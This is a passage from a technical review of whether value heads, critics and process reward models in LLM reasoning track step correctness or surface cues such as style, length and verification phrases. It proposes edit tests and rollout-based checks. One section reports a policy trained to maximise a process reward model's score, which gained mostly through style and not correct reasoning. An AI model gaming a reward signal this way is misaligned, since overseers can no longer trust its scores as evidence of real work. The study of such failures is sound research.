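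The same kind of sentence can be associated with correct or incorrect answers, depending on where it comes. Exploring followed by monitoring had a coefficient of +0.41, while exploring followed directly by verifying had a coefficient of −0.45. A successful check is evidence that a result is right, but a policy may also check in response to an apparent error. The regression did not control for problem difficulty, which may explain part of these associations. Length can also explain them. For example, Althoubi's count of hedging words no longer predicted correctness after a correction for length.

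Formatting can determine the outcome label because a grading program may mark any answer it cannot parse as wrong. Subhnil and colleagues found at least 2,853 such answers from the smaller of their two models and 2,994 from the larger. A head trained on these labels can lower its loss by recognising badly formatted answers.

Fluency becomes a cue for correctness when most fluent text in the training data is correct. PRM800K, a collection of human judgements of solution steps, is an example. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that 73.1% of its steps are correct, although only 14.2% of its full solutions are. They argue that process reward models trained on such labels learn to approve steps that merely look plausible. Outcome labels have a different balance of correct and incorrect examples, but a value head could learn a similar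 cue if the policy's failures include garbled or repetitive text.

### A critic that reacted to contradictions but not to errors

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with PPO and examined the critic's value at each token. The value rose when the policy verified a conclusion or adopted a promising approach, but not at the earlier steps that led to the conclusion. It fell when the policy identified a contradiction or resorted to guessing, but not at the error that had caused the contradiction. They concluded that the critic worked as a "semantic classifier", which distinguishes kinds of statement without detecting whether they are true.

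The evidence for this is thin. Wu and colleagues say it comes from preliminary experiments, and they show two sample answers to competition problems. The value falls at a contradiction in one and rises at a verification in the other. They do not report how many errors they examined or how often the value failed to fall, and they did not compare the values with rollouts.

The same critic predicted final outcomes well. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, its value at the last token had an AUROC of 0.881 and the lowest calibration error of the 15 models and methods compared. If the observation about intermediate steps holds up, the critic's value is a real example of a score that predicts success without locating mistakes.

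Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training target, since the critic estimates final success rather than the correctness of the current step. But a perfect estimate of continuation value would not show this pattern either. Suppose V(s) is 0.8 before an error, and that the policy then notices the resulting contradiction half the time, recovers in 60% of those cases, and otherwise fails. V(s) drops to 0.3 at the error and rises to 0.6 if the policy notices the contradiction, because noticing it is the only way to recover. A critic that missed the error would stay at 0.8 and then fall to 0.6 when the policy noticed the contradiction, as if it could not check the steps but believed the policy's own comments on them.

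If a value head cannot check the steps itself, it is sensible for it to react to the policy's comments about its own checks. Suppose a conclusion is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the policy's check approves 95% of right conclusions and 30% of wrong ones. After an approving check, the conclusion is right with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30) = 0.76. Raising the value from 0.5 to 0.76 is therefore justified on average, but the head would raise it just as much for a wrong conclusion that the policy had approved.

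### Experiments that edit the text

Style is easier to isolate than length or solvability because a researcher can rewrite a solution and score it again. Most experiments of this kind use process reward models, which are usually separate models rather than heads attached to the policy.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models in *Reward Under Attack*. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the probability of success, which makes it more like a value head than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to find the first error. They used GPT-4o to edit existing solutions and check that each edit had the intended effect. They also inspected every pair whose score changed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in score.

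| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

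These models were not reading style alone, because both scores fell sharply when the numbers in the question were changed and the solution was not. But a model could detect this mismatch without following the argument, by checking whether the numbers in the solution also appear in the question. The row for unrelated questions is hard to interpret because the paper's text describes Skywork's changes as clustering near −0.8 and Qwen's near zero, which does not match the averages.

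Skywork's weak response to unfounded assumptions may not be a fault. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, the edit takes a remainder calculation and adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20. If the policy would ignore the assumption and still get the right answer, the step is invalid but the continuation value hardly changes.

A score that stays stable when ordinary solutions are rephrased can still depend on style in other text. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy to maximise the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, then rephrased the policy's answers to new problems. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's answers averaged 0.246. They attribute the 0.169 lost by rephrasing, 43% of the total gain, to style. The rest of the gain did not come from correct reasoning either, since the policy's accuracy on its training problems never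 exceeded about 4%. They do not report how much rephrasing lowered the score of the untrained policy's answers, which would have been a useful control.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested the effect of confident wording directly by adding markers such as "clearly" and "by definition" to solutions. They scored 4,687 solutions with five process reward models. About half were correct solutions into which a language model had inserted an error while keeping the style, and a manual review of 200 found the style intact in 98%. Before any other edits, score and correctness correlated at 0.381 for Math-Shepherd and between 0.100 and 0.434 for the other models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.381 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72.

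The confidence markers reduced Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.011, and the placebo, neutral filler text, reduced it by 0.012, so the markers had no visible effect of their own on this measure. The markers did raise the score by more than a tenth in 6.5% of solutions for Math-Shepherd and 13.9% for Qwen. But that threshold includes small changes, such as a rise from 0.05 to 0.06, and Shihab and colleagues don't give the same percentages for the placebo.

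Adding steps that restate or verify earlier work had a larger effect. It lowered the correlation by 0.128 for Math-Shepherd and 0.089 for Qwen, and it raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. Averaging over steps can cause such a rise. If eight steps average 0.60, adding two harmless steps that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.67, even though no original step scores higher. A value head read at a single token does not have this problem, although it could still respond to the word "verify".

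*PRMBench* (2025) uses the opposite edit, in which a language model inserts plausible errors into correct solutions. Agrawal and colleagues report that Qwen's process reward model accepted 95.4% of the benchmark's correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of the flawed ones. GenPRM-7B accepted 52.3% of the correct steps and rejected 73.9% of the flawed ones. Part of this difference may come from the models' acceptance thresholds rather than their ability to tell correct steps from flawed ones. Some of the benchmark's errors are also just redundant steps, which should do little to lower a solution's continuation value.

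### A two-way edit test for a value head

A score should change when the construct it measures changes, and otherwise stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* why a test needs both conditions. A judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable under paraphrase, and one that changes its verdict after any edit never misses an error, but neither has to evaluate the content it is judging.

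Chen and colleagues applied both conditions to seven language models that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the cut-offs so that each judge kept its verdict for at least 90% of the edits that should not change it. At those cut-offs, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of such edits, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

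For a value head, the test would start from a prefix that the policy wrote itself, cut off just after a correct step and before any statement of the final answer. Suppose that step is "So 17 × 24 = 408." The researcher prepares three edited versions:

- a paraphrase that changes the style and keeps the step correct, such as "I think 17 × 24 might be 408."
- a minimal error that keeps the style, such as "So 17 × 24 = 418."
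- a placebo that changes neither, such as "Thus 17 × 24 = 408."

The head scores all four versions at the end of the step, and the researcher samples rollouts from each because an edit can change the continuation value unpredictably. For example, a policy that has just written "I think" may be more likely to check the product, and one that has written 418 may correct the mistake.

| What the head reads | Paraphrase | Minimal error | Placebo |
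|---|---|---|---|
| Step validity | No change | Falls | No change |
| Continuation value | Changes as the rollout rate does | Changes as the rollout rate does | Changes as the rollout rate does, usually hardly at all |
| Style | Changes with the style | No change | No change |
| How unusual the text is | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Suppose the average score is 0.70 before the edits and changes by −0.03 for the placebo, −0.04 for the paraphrase and −0.25 for the error. Relative to the placebo, the paraphrase effect is −0.01 and the error effect is −0.22. If the error lowers the rollout rate by 0.40 and the placebo leaves it unchanged, the head's 0.22 drop relative to the placebo is a little over half the drop in the rollout rate. Dividing the paraphrase effect by the error effect would give a measure similar to Klein's edit sensitivity.

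The researcher should also run the test in reverse, by correcting errors that the policy made on its own. A head that lowers its score whenever the text looks edited would pass the minimal-error test but fail this one, because its score would fall after the correction too.

With 16 rollouts before an edit and 16 after, the difference between the two rates for a single prefix has a standard deviation of up to 0.18, so the test needs many prefixes. The placebo edits can also set the threshold for a meaningful change in the head's score. If 95% of them move the score by less than 0.05, the researcher can count how many minimal errors move it by more than that.

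### Ways an edit can fail

An edit may change more than the researcher intended. Three annotators reviewed a sample of 500 solutions edited by Shihab and colleagues and judged the reasoning still valid in 98.9% of those with added confidence markers, but in only 88.7% of those with reordered steps. Hedging is a particular problem because whether it affects correctness depends on what is being measured. For Chen and colleagues, removing a hedge changes the correct verdict because it makes a claim stronger than its evidence. For a value head, "408" and "maybe 408" are equally accurate results, but the policy may continue differently after each.

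Editing can also leave superficial artefacts in synthetic errors, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that models may exploit these artefacts. One precaution is to produce the correct and incorrect versions by the same procedure. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) does this by translating both from the same formal facts into English, but its translation prompt includes whether the step is correct, which could affect the wording.

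Controlling for one surface cue may create another. In RewardBench, a set of paired responses for testing reward models, the better response had to be no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response was therefore correct in 59.7% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one beats guessing. Across five public label sets, classifiers that saw only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels.

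The position of the final answer matters too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that in a 7-billion-parameter model, corrupting the closing answer text had an effect of −0.595, compared with −0.083 for a middle step. If an edited solution still ends with its original answer, a head may respond to whether the solution matches that answer rather than to the edited step itself. Ending the prefix at the edited step avoids this.

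The hardest problem is text that the policy would never have written. A policy that reliably multiplies two-digit numbers may never write the error "17 × 24 = 418". The continuation value is still well defined, because the policy can continue from any text, but the head has not trained on hidden states like these. A wrong score there may be poor evidence of how the head treats the policy's real mistakes. Researchers can measure how probable the edited tokens are under the policy and discard the least likely edits. They can also avoid editing by sampling the next step many times from the same prefix and pairing correct and incorrect versions with nearly identical wording. The policy wrote both versions in these pairs, but they exist only where it sometimes makes the error.

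### What the head adds to a text baseline

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction when a researcher adds a new measure to the information already available. For a value head, it is

gain = AUROC(text baseline and head) − AUROC(text baseline).

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends this check, together with discriminant evidence, as the main way to test whether a measure built from text embeddings captures only topic or style.

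The result depends on the strength of the baseline. Subhnil and colleagues built theirs from eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number and length of the sentences. A gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the 4-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.77 on the 8-billion-parameter model's. The hidden-state probe reached 0.81 on both. Its lead was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse, so comparing the probe with that alone would have made its lead look larger.

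Adding the probe's score to the eleven features improved the prediction, so the probe carried some information that the baseline had missed. That information could still be style, because eleven counts measure style imperfectly. A more capable text reader is a stricter baseline because it misses less of the style. In Kirin's study, the fine-tuned text classifier did about as well as the probe across questions.

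*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used a much broader baseline that combined the answer itself, its surface form, its full text, the prompt, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated samples. Someone reading a single answer can't see the last two, so the baseline had more information than a reader would.

They tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. One task was open recall, in which the model had to supply the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other was multiple choice. The AUROCs for detecting errors were as follows.

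| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Open recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

Hidden states alone did better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added much less on open recall. A probe's high AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds. For Qwen, reading the hidden states from separate statements about whether each identifier exists raised the open-recall gain to only 0.0043.

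The baseline on open recall was already close to perfect, so there was little left to gain. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. The same identifiers could occur in training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fabricated. Each of the four gains in the table is between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1. The difference between the gains of 0.004 and 0.039 therefore mostly reflects how easy the task was for the baseline.

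The gain also depended on the baseline. For Llama on multiple choice, the gain was 0.0596 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.0387 when it also included the model's full response. Removing the token probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline increased the gain for both models, but only because the baseline got worse. The method of reading the hidden states also mattered. For Qwen on multiple choice, a small neural network gained 0.0045, with an interval that included zero, while logistic regression gained 0.0289 over the same baseline.

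These results concern factual errors in short answers, where Li, Ma and Wang read the hidden states at the identifier or the answer letter. The results show how to measure a gain, but not how large it would be for a value head partway through a derivation.

### Privileged access and representation

A defender of value heads can reply that this comparison asks for something impossible. The hidden states are a function of the prefix, as Subhnil and colleagues point out, so they cannot contain information about the outcome that the prefix lacks. In symbols, if h = f(s), then

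P(Y = 1 | s, h) = P(Y = 1 | s).

A text reader with unlimited ability and full knowledge of the policy could compute the hidden states from the text, so it would gain nothing from being given them. Real readers are limited, so a gain shows that the hidden states make some information easier to extract. The text "17 × 24 = 418" is enough to show that the step is false, but a classifier that counts words cannot detect the error. If the policy's layers have already computed the product, a linear probe on the hidden states might detect the mismatch.

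The reply is correct, but it defends only the representation claim, that the policy's hidden states encode the correctness of its reasoning in a form that a simple probe can use. A text reader that matches the probe does not refute this claim, because the policy and the reader may both have worked out the same fact from the same words. A second claim is privileged access, that the hidden states reveal something about the policy's reasoning that an outside reader of the same text cannot find. A text reader that matches the probe, and leaves it nothing to add, does refute this second claim for that probe and that task.

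What the match implies for representation depends on how the text reader works. If a strong language model matches the head by checking each step, both may be tracking correctness. If a count of hedges and verification words matches it, the head's accuracy gives no reason to think that it reads anything deeper, though it still might. The two predictors could also reach the same AUROC by getting different answers right, which is why the gain from combining them is more informative than a comparison of their separate scores. The two-way edit test then has to establish whether the head responds to the error or to the wording. (Whether the policy itself uses the signal, for instance in how confident it sounds, takes an intervention on the hidden states to find out.)

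A researcher can test privileged access more directly by giving the same prefixes to a second language model and training a probe on its hidden states. Both probes then use a large model's processing, but only one has access to the policy's own. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made a similar comparison with a separate model's embeddings, but only on questions. Repeating the comparison partway through an answer, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, would show whether the policy's own hidden states have any advantage once the policy has begun to reason.

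## Does the value move when a reasoning step goes right or wrong?

Tracking how a value head's score changes within one answer is a stricter test than comparing score levels across different answers, because the question stays the same. A head whose score reflects only how solvable the question is can have a high AUROC across answers, but its score will not change within one.

Suppose a policy solves a question 60% of the time. The true continuation value starts at 0.6 and ends at 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, so its changes add up to +0.4 over a correct answer and −0.6 over a wrong one. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses this decomposition to show that a token should get positive credit in reinforcement learning exactly when it raises the probability of success. A head that outputs 0.6 at every token has the right average but misses all of these changes.

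*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits a critic's squared error into error in its average level over the answer and error in its movement around that average. Suppose the true value at four points is 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 because the reasoning fails after the second point. A head that outputs 0.5 at all four has no level error but a movement error of 0.09. A head that outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 drops where the reasoning fails, so it has no movement error, though it has a level error of 0.01.

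Holding the question constant doesn't remove every confound. Tone and expected remaining length still vary from step to step, and if a critic's score rises on verification phrases, it will do so within an answer too. The score can also drift with position, so a drop at a faulty step means little unless it is larger than the usual change at that position.

### How far one token should move the value

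Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change. Let s be the prefix and a the next token. Among all continuations from s, a share V(s) succeed, so

V(s, a) = V(s) × P(a | s, success) / P(a | s)

1 − V(s, a) = (1 − V(s)) × P(a | s, failure) / P(a | s).

Dividing one line by the other cancels P(a | s). Taking logarithms, and writing logit V for the log-odds log(V/(1 − V)), gives

logit V(s, a) − logit V(s) = log [P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure)].

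Each new token changes the log-odds of success by the log of the ratio between the token's probability given eventual success and its probability given eventual failure. Wang and colleagues prove this for a fixed policy, a right-or-wrong reward and no discounting, when the probability of success V(s) is strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose V(s) = 0.6, so the odds are 1.5, and the next token is "only" in 5% of the continuations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. If the policy writes "only", the odds fall by a factor of six to 0.25, which lowers the log-odds by about 1.79, from 0.41 to −1.39, and the value falls to 0.2. The policy writes something else 85% of the time, and the value then averages 0.67, so the average over both cases is still 0.6.

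A token that is equally common in successes and failures should leave the value unchanged, however confident it sounds. A hedge that is more common in failures should lower the value, even if every step is valid. The identity therefore describes how the value should move if the head tracks continuation value, but not if it tracks step validity. The size of the move also depends on the starting value. A sixfold fall in the odds takes a value of 0.6 down to 0.2, but a value of 0.99 only to 0.94.

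### Critics that rank answers but barely move

Kazemnejad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a critic could look well trained and still be almost useless for comparing steps. They sampled five next steps from the same prefix, ran 256 rollouts from each, and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest success rate. For most of training, the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model picked that step at a rate near the 20% expected by chance. Yet across their tasks, the critics' explained variance, a standard measure of fit to the outcomes, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Much of such a fit can come from some questions being easier to solve than others.

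Most steps in their data hardly changed the chance of success, so some of the five options must have been nearly tied. Near-ties don't fully explain the failure, because estimates from a few rollouts picked the best step far more reliably. The critic's errors also grew later in the answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early prefixes resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later prefixes are more varied.

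Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's value moves in the same direction as the rollout rate between neighbouring positions in an answer. At five points in the training of Qwen3-8B-Base, they took eight answers to each of 64 questions and ran 128 rollouts from nine positions in each answer. For a standard critic, agreement fell from 50.34% at the first checkpoint to 45.91% at the last. In the sin²x example, the critic's value rose by 0.036 while the rollout rate fell almost to zero.

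Even 50% may be too low a baseline. In the example with "only", the value rises slightly 85% of the time and falls sharply 15% of the time. A head that always predicted a small rise would get the direction right 85% of the time but miss every serious mistake. A useful test would compare the head with a constant guess and report large falls separately.

Wang and colleagues' own method, TPPO, builds the log-odds identity into the critic. At every token, the critic outputs an increment rather than a fresh value estimate, and a sigmoid turns the running total into a probability. For example, increments of 0.4 and −1.8 give values of 0.60 and then 0.20. The critic still trains only on final outcomes, and nothing guarantees that its increments match the true likelihood ratios. To isolate the effect of this design, Wang and colleagues trained three critics on the same fixed policy. The table gives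 each critic's agreement with rollouts on the direction of value changes, with 95% intervals.

| Critic and loss | All nonzero changes in the rollout rate | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% (49.2–51.8) | 51.2% (49.6–52.7) |
| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% (49.3–52.1) | 51.1% (49.5–52.7) |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% (51.7–53.8) | 53.9% (52.6–55.3) |

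The new critic still gets the direction wrong almost half the time. But when Wang and colleagues trained policies with it, average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were higher than with standard PPO, by 7.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter base model and 8.4 points for the 8-billion one. A critic can evidently help training even if its value doesn't reliably move the right way at individual steps, perhaps because each update averages over many tokens. Better reasoning scores are therefore poor evidence that the critic's value tracks whether the reasoning is correct.

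Wang and colleagues also report that, from the second checkpoint on, the new critic gave credit the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because credit here is the outcome minus the value, so its sign depends only on the outcome whenever the value is strictly between 0 and 1. If every rollout from a prefix ends the way the original answer did, the reference credit is exactly zero, and almost any critic counts as wrong. Such prefixes were probably more common under standard PPO, where the rollout rate did not change over 51% of intervals at the last checkpoint, compared with 32% under TPPO. This 19-point gap nearly equals the 19.4-point gain in sign accuracy, and the gap and the gain are within two points of each other at the other four checkpoints.

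Li and colleagues offer an explanation for why standard critics move so little. The usual training loss compares every value in an answer with the same outcome R. If v̄ is the average of the values v₁ to v_T, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v_t − v̄)².

The second term penalises any movement within the answer. For a correct answer, values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.187, while a constant 0.6 gives 0.160. With unlimited data, this penalty would not matter, because movement that predicts the outcome lowers the total loss across answers. With limited data, the safest way to reduce the loss may be to learn one value for each answer and predict it throughout. Neighbouring prefixes also differ by only one token, so their training updates are nearly the same and tend to make their values similar.

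In Li and colleagues' training runs, the standard critic got better at separating correct from incorrect answers, but its values varied less within each answer. They found similar smoothing in FrozenLake, a small maze game where they could compare the critic's values with the true values, so noisy rollouts are unlikely to be the only cause. Applying the loss at three or four widely spaced positions per answer reduced the critic's error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position. It also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 37.6% to 45.6%. Three randomly placed positions gave 36.6%, so using fewer positions was not enough by itself.

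### Where an answer stops being recoverable

Critics have to follow a policy that keeps changing. Subhnil and colleagues avoided this by training probes on the frozen hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model generate 144,000 answers to hard mathematics problems, split each answer into steps of at least 400 tokens, and ran rollouts from about 60% of the steps in the wrong answers.

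The best reachable value at a step is the highest continuation value at that step or any later one in the same answer. An answer counts as unrecoverable once its best reachable value falls to 0.1 or below. Suppose the continuation values at steps 0 to 4 are 0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The best reachable values are then 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.05 and 0, so the answer becomes unrecoverable at step 3. The drop to 0.1 at step 1 does not count, because the policy recovered at step 2.

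This gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the answer is unrecoverable from the question onwards. In a near miss, it remains recoverable at every step checked. In a PIT, it is recoverable at first but becomes unrecoverable partway through. Subhnil and colleagues call the step where this happens the PIT step. About 53% of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers were capability gaps, 38% were PITs and 9% were near misses.

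Subhnil and colleagues trained a confidence probe on final outcomes. At the last step, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the 8-billion-parameter model's PITs, 80% of its capability gaps and 47% of its near misses, which they count as missed errors. These high rates are consistent with the probe's good calibration, because only 17% of all answers were labelled wrong, and a calibrated probe can score most of those above 0.5. The difference between the types is harder to explain if the probe tracks continuation value, because it should then give lower final scores to PITs, from which the policy almost never recovers, than to near misses. Instead, it scored a random PIT above a random near miss 76% of the time.

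With question difficulty, answer length, the position of the final answer and the best reachable value at the start held fixed, the miss rate at 8 billion parameters was still 12.5 percentage points higher for PITs than for near misses. At 4 billion it was 3.7 points higher, below the 8 points that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect that would count. The probe may be responding to how settled the answer is, though they did not test this. A policy that has settled on a wrong answer will repeat it in every rollout, while a less settled policy will sometimes reach the right one.

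A second probe reversed the order, scoring a random PIT above a random near miss only 40% of the time. It read the same hidden states, but its training labels were rollout rates for wrong answers and final outcomes for correct ones. The hidden states therefore support either order, and researchers who each trained only one of these probes could have reached opposite conclusions about what the model represents. The labels may not be the only reason, since the probes also differed in training schedule, step weighting, and whether they could look ahead in the answer.

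The confidence probe's score barely moved at the PIT step, where recovery was lost. At 8 billion parameters, the score there was 0.035 lower than at other steps of the same answer, but only 0.005 lower than at steps of similar depth. At 4 billion, with about a tenth as many cases, there was no difference from steps of similar depth. The true drop can also be small, because the best reachable value was usually already low just before a PIT step.

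Subhnil and colleagues then tested whether any probe could locate the PIT step to within two steps. Their baseline used only the length of the answer and always placed the PIT step at a fixed fraction of the way through. PIT steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, so this baseline does fairly well.

| Model and probe | Probe | Length rule | Runs in which the probe won |
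|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained to point to the PIT step | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, trained on final outcomes, guessing the largest drop in its value | 30.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |
| 4B, trained on rollout rates | 36.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, trained on rollout rates | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The second row comes closest to testing an ordinary value head, because it uses the change in an outcome-trained score to find the failure. No single probe beat the length rule. The average of five pointing probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings (interval 0.2 to 5.0), so the hidden states probably contain a little information about the PIT step beyond what length provides. The probe trained on rollout rates was also inaccurate on individual steps, with a larger average error than always predicting zero.

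A probe that sees only the prefix also cannot use later steps. In the example above, the rate has fallen to 0.1 at step 1, and whether it recovers depends on what the policy writes next. This limitation does not explain the pointing probes' poor results, because they read the whole answer.

A separate classifier could distinguish capability gaps from PITs in failed answers. It used transcoder features, which approximate a layer's computation with many rarely active units. At 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline that didn't use hidden states.

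Subhnil and colleagues describe two limits on the search for the PIT step. A processing fault made the probes read each step's hidden state up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the answers, the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier one, and the researchers did not rerun the tests with corrected positions. They think noise in the labels matters more. Of the 815 shared answers labelled as PITs in one collection of rollouts, 84 had a different failure type in the other. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe would score against such labels.

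### How many rollouts a change needs

The change in value across a step is estimated as the difference between two rollout success rates, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single rate. With eight rollouts per rate and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 for the change and 0.18 for a single rate. If a bad step lowers the true value from 0.55 to 0.45, an estimate from eight rollouts on each side of the step will fall 56% of the time, stay the same 18% of the time and rise 26% of the time. With 128 rollouts, as Wang and colleagues used, the standard error of the change is 0.06, and the estimate moves in the right direction about 95% of the time. It takes about 200 rollouts on each side for a change of 0.1 to be twice its standard error, and about 5,000 for a change of 0.02.

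Since most steps hardly change the chance of success, most of the changes in an answer have no reliable sign. This can make a good head look poor. If a head gets the true direction right with probability q, and rollouts do so independently with probability r, the two agree with probability

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

If rollouts identify the direction of a change correctly only 60% of the time (r = 0.6), even a perfect head would agree with them only 60% of the time. But noise on this scale does not explain the low agreement of the critics that Wang and colleagues tested. With r = 0.8, their observed agreement of 52.7% implies a true accuracy of only 54.5%, and restricting the test to larger changes raised the observed agreement by about one percentage point.

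Noise also affects which step is labelled as the PIT step. With eight rollouts, a single success gives a rate of 0.125, above the 0.1 threshold. If the true value is 0.05 at each of five later steps, the chance of at least one success among the 40 rollouts is 87%, and that success would move the labelled PIT step later. Subhnil and colleagues used 16 rollouts at some prefixes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The labelling method could therefore account for part of the strength of their length rule.

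Looking only at large observed changes helps, but it overstates their size, because changes inflated by chance are more likely to be selected. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of rollouts to choose the steps and a fresh set to measure the changes. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead builds uncertainty into the score by training a model to predict both a success rate and how reliable that rate is, then subtracting half the estimated standard deviation from the rate, so that uncertain steps get lower scores.

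### Labels from rollouts and labels from people

More rollouts reduce the noise but still measure continuation value. Testing whether a head responds to invalid steps requires labels for the steps themselves. The most widely used set of such labels is ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. People marked the first wrong step in each solution or found no errors. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting solutions without errors.

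In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used ProcessBench to check rollout labels against human ones. They ran eight rollouts from every step with four different models and marked the first step from which none succeeded as the error. On questions that a model rarely solved, its rollouts tended to place the error too early, because the model failed even from a valid prefix. Rollouts placed the error too late when the model could repair the mistake. For the stronger of two models compared, these cases were concentrated in questions it usually solved. Both kinds of label are wrong about whether a step is valid, but not about the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from it.

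One of Ding and colleagues' corrections divides the rollout rate by the model's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. After a valid step, a rollout rate of 0.2 becomes 1 if the success rate on the question is 0.2, but 0.25 if it is 0.8. In effect, this replaces the level with a change since the start of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly judges each step on ProcessBench by the score after it minus the score before it. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that step scores work better as relative signals than as absolute targets.

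The choice of labels affects what a model learns. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. In the best-of-eight test, the model chose among eight answers to each question. The other test used an easy and a hard part of ProcessBench, and the last two columns show how many of the error-free solutions the model accepted on each.

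| Source of labels | Best-of-eight accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | Accepted, grade-school | Accepted, olympiad-level (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (860,000 examples) | 65.9% | 40.1 | 91.2% | 54.4% |
| A judge model (same examples) | 65.3% | 46.5 | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| People (264,000 examples) | 64.9% | 56.5 | 95.3% | 86.3% |

The model trained on rollouts was best at choosing answers and worst at finding errors. The differences in choosing were small, though, and a majority vote did better than all three models, at 66.2%. On the hard problems, the rollout-trained model reported an error in almost half of the solutions that had none. A model that had learned continuation value would do this on problems too hard for the policy. But a model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of rollout labels, accepted 95.0% of the error-free hard solutions and found the first error in only 4.0%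 of the flawed ones. Training on rollouts therefore doesn't always produce a model that gives low scores on hard problems.

Later work also finds step labels hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, while a model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, reports that models better at judging steps are also better at judging final outcomes. This may only mean that stronger models are better at both, and it does not show that one score can measure both.

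For a value head, the most informative steps are those where the human label and the rollouts disagree.

| | Rollout rate falls | Rollout rate holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Invalid step** | An error the policy does not repair | An error the policy usually repairs |
| **Valid step** | A sound step towards a dead end | Ordinary progress |

A head that tracks step validity and one that tracks continuation value should both drop at an unrepaired error and not during ordinary progress, so a test set with only these two cases cannot distinguish them. It should also include repaired errors, where only the validity head should drop, and valid steps into dead ends, where only the continuation head should. The answers should come from the head's own policy, because whether an error gets repaired depends on which policy continues from it. People would have to label those answers before anyone saw the rollouts.

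## How much of the agreement between measures comes from a shared method?

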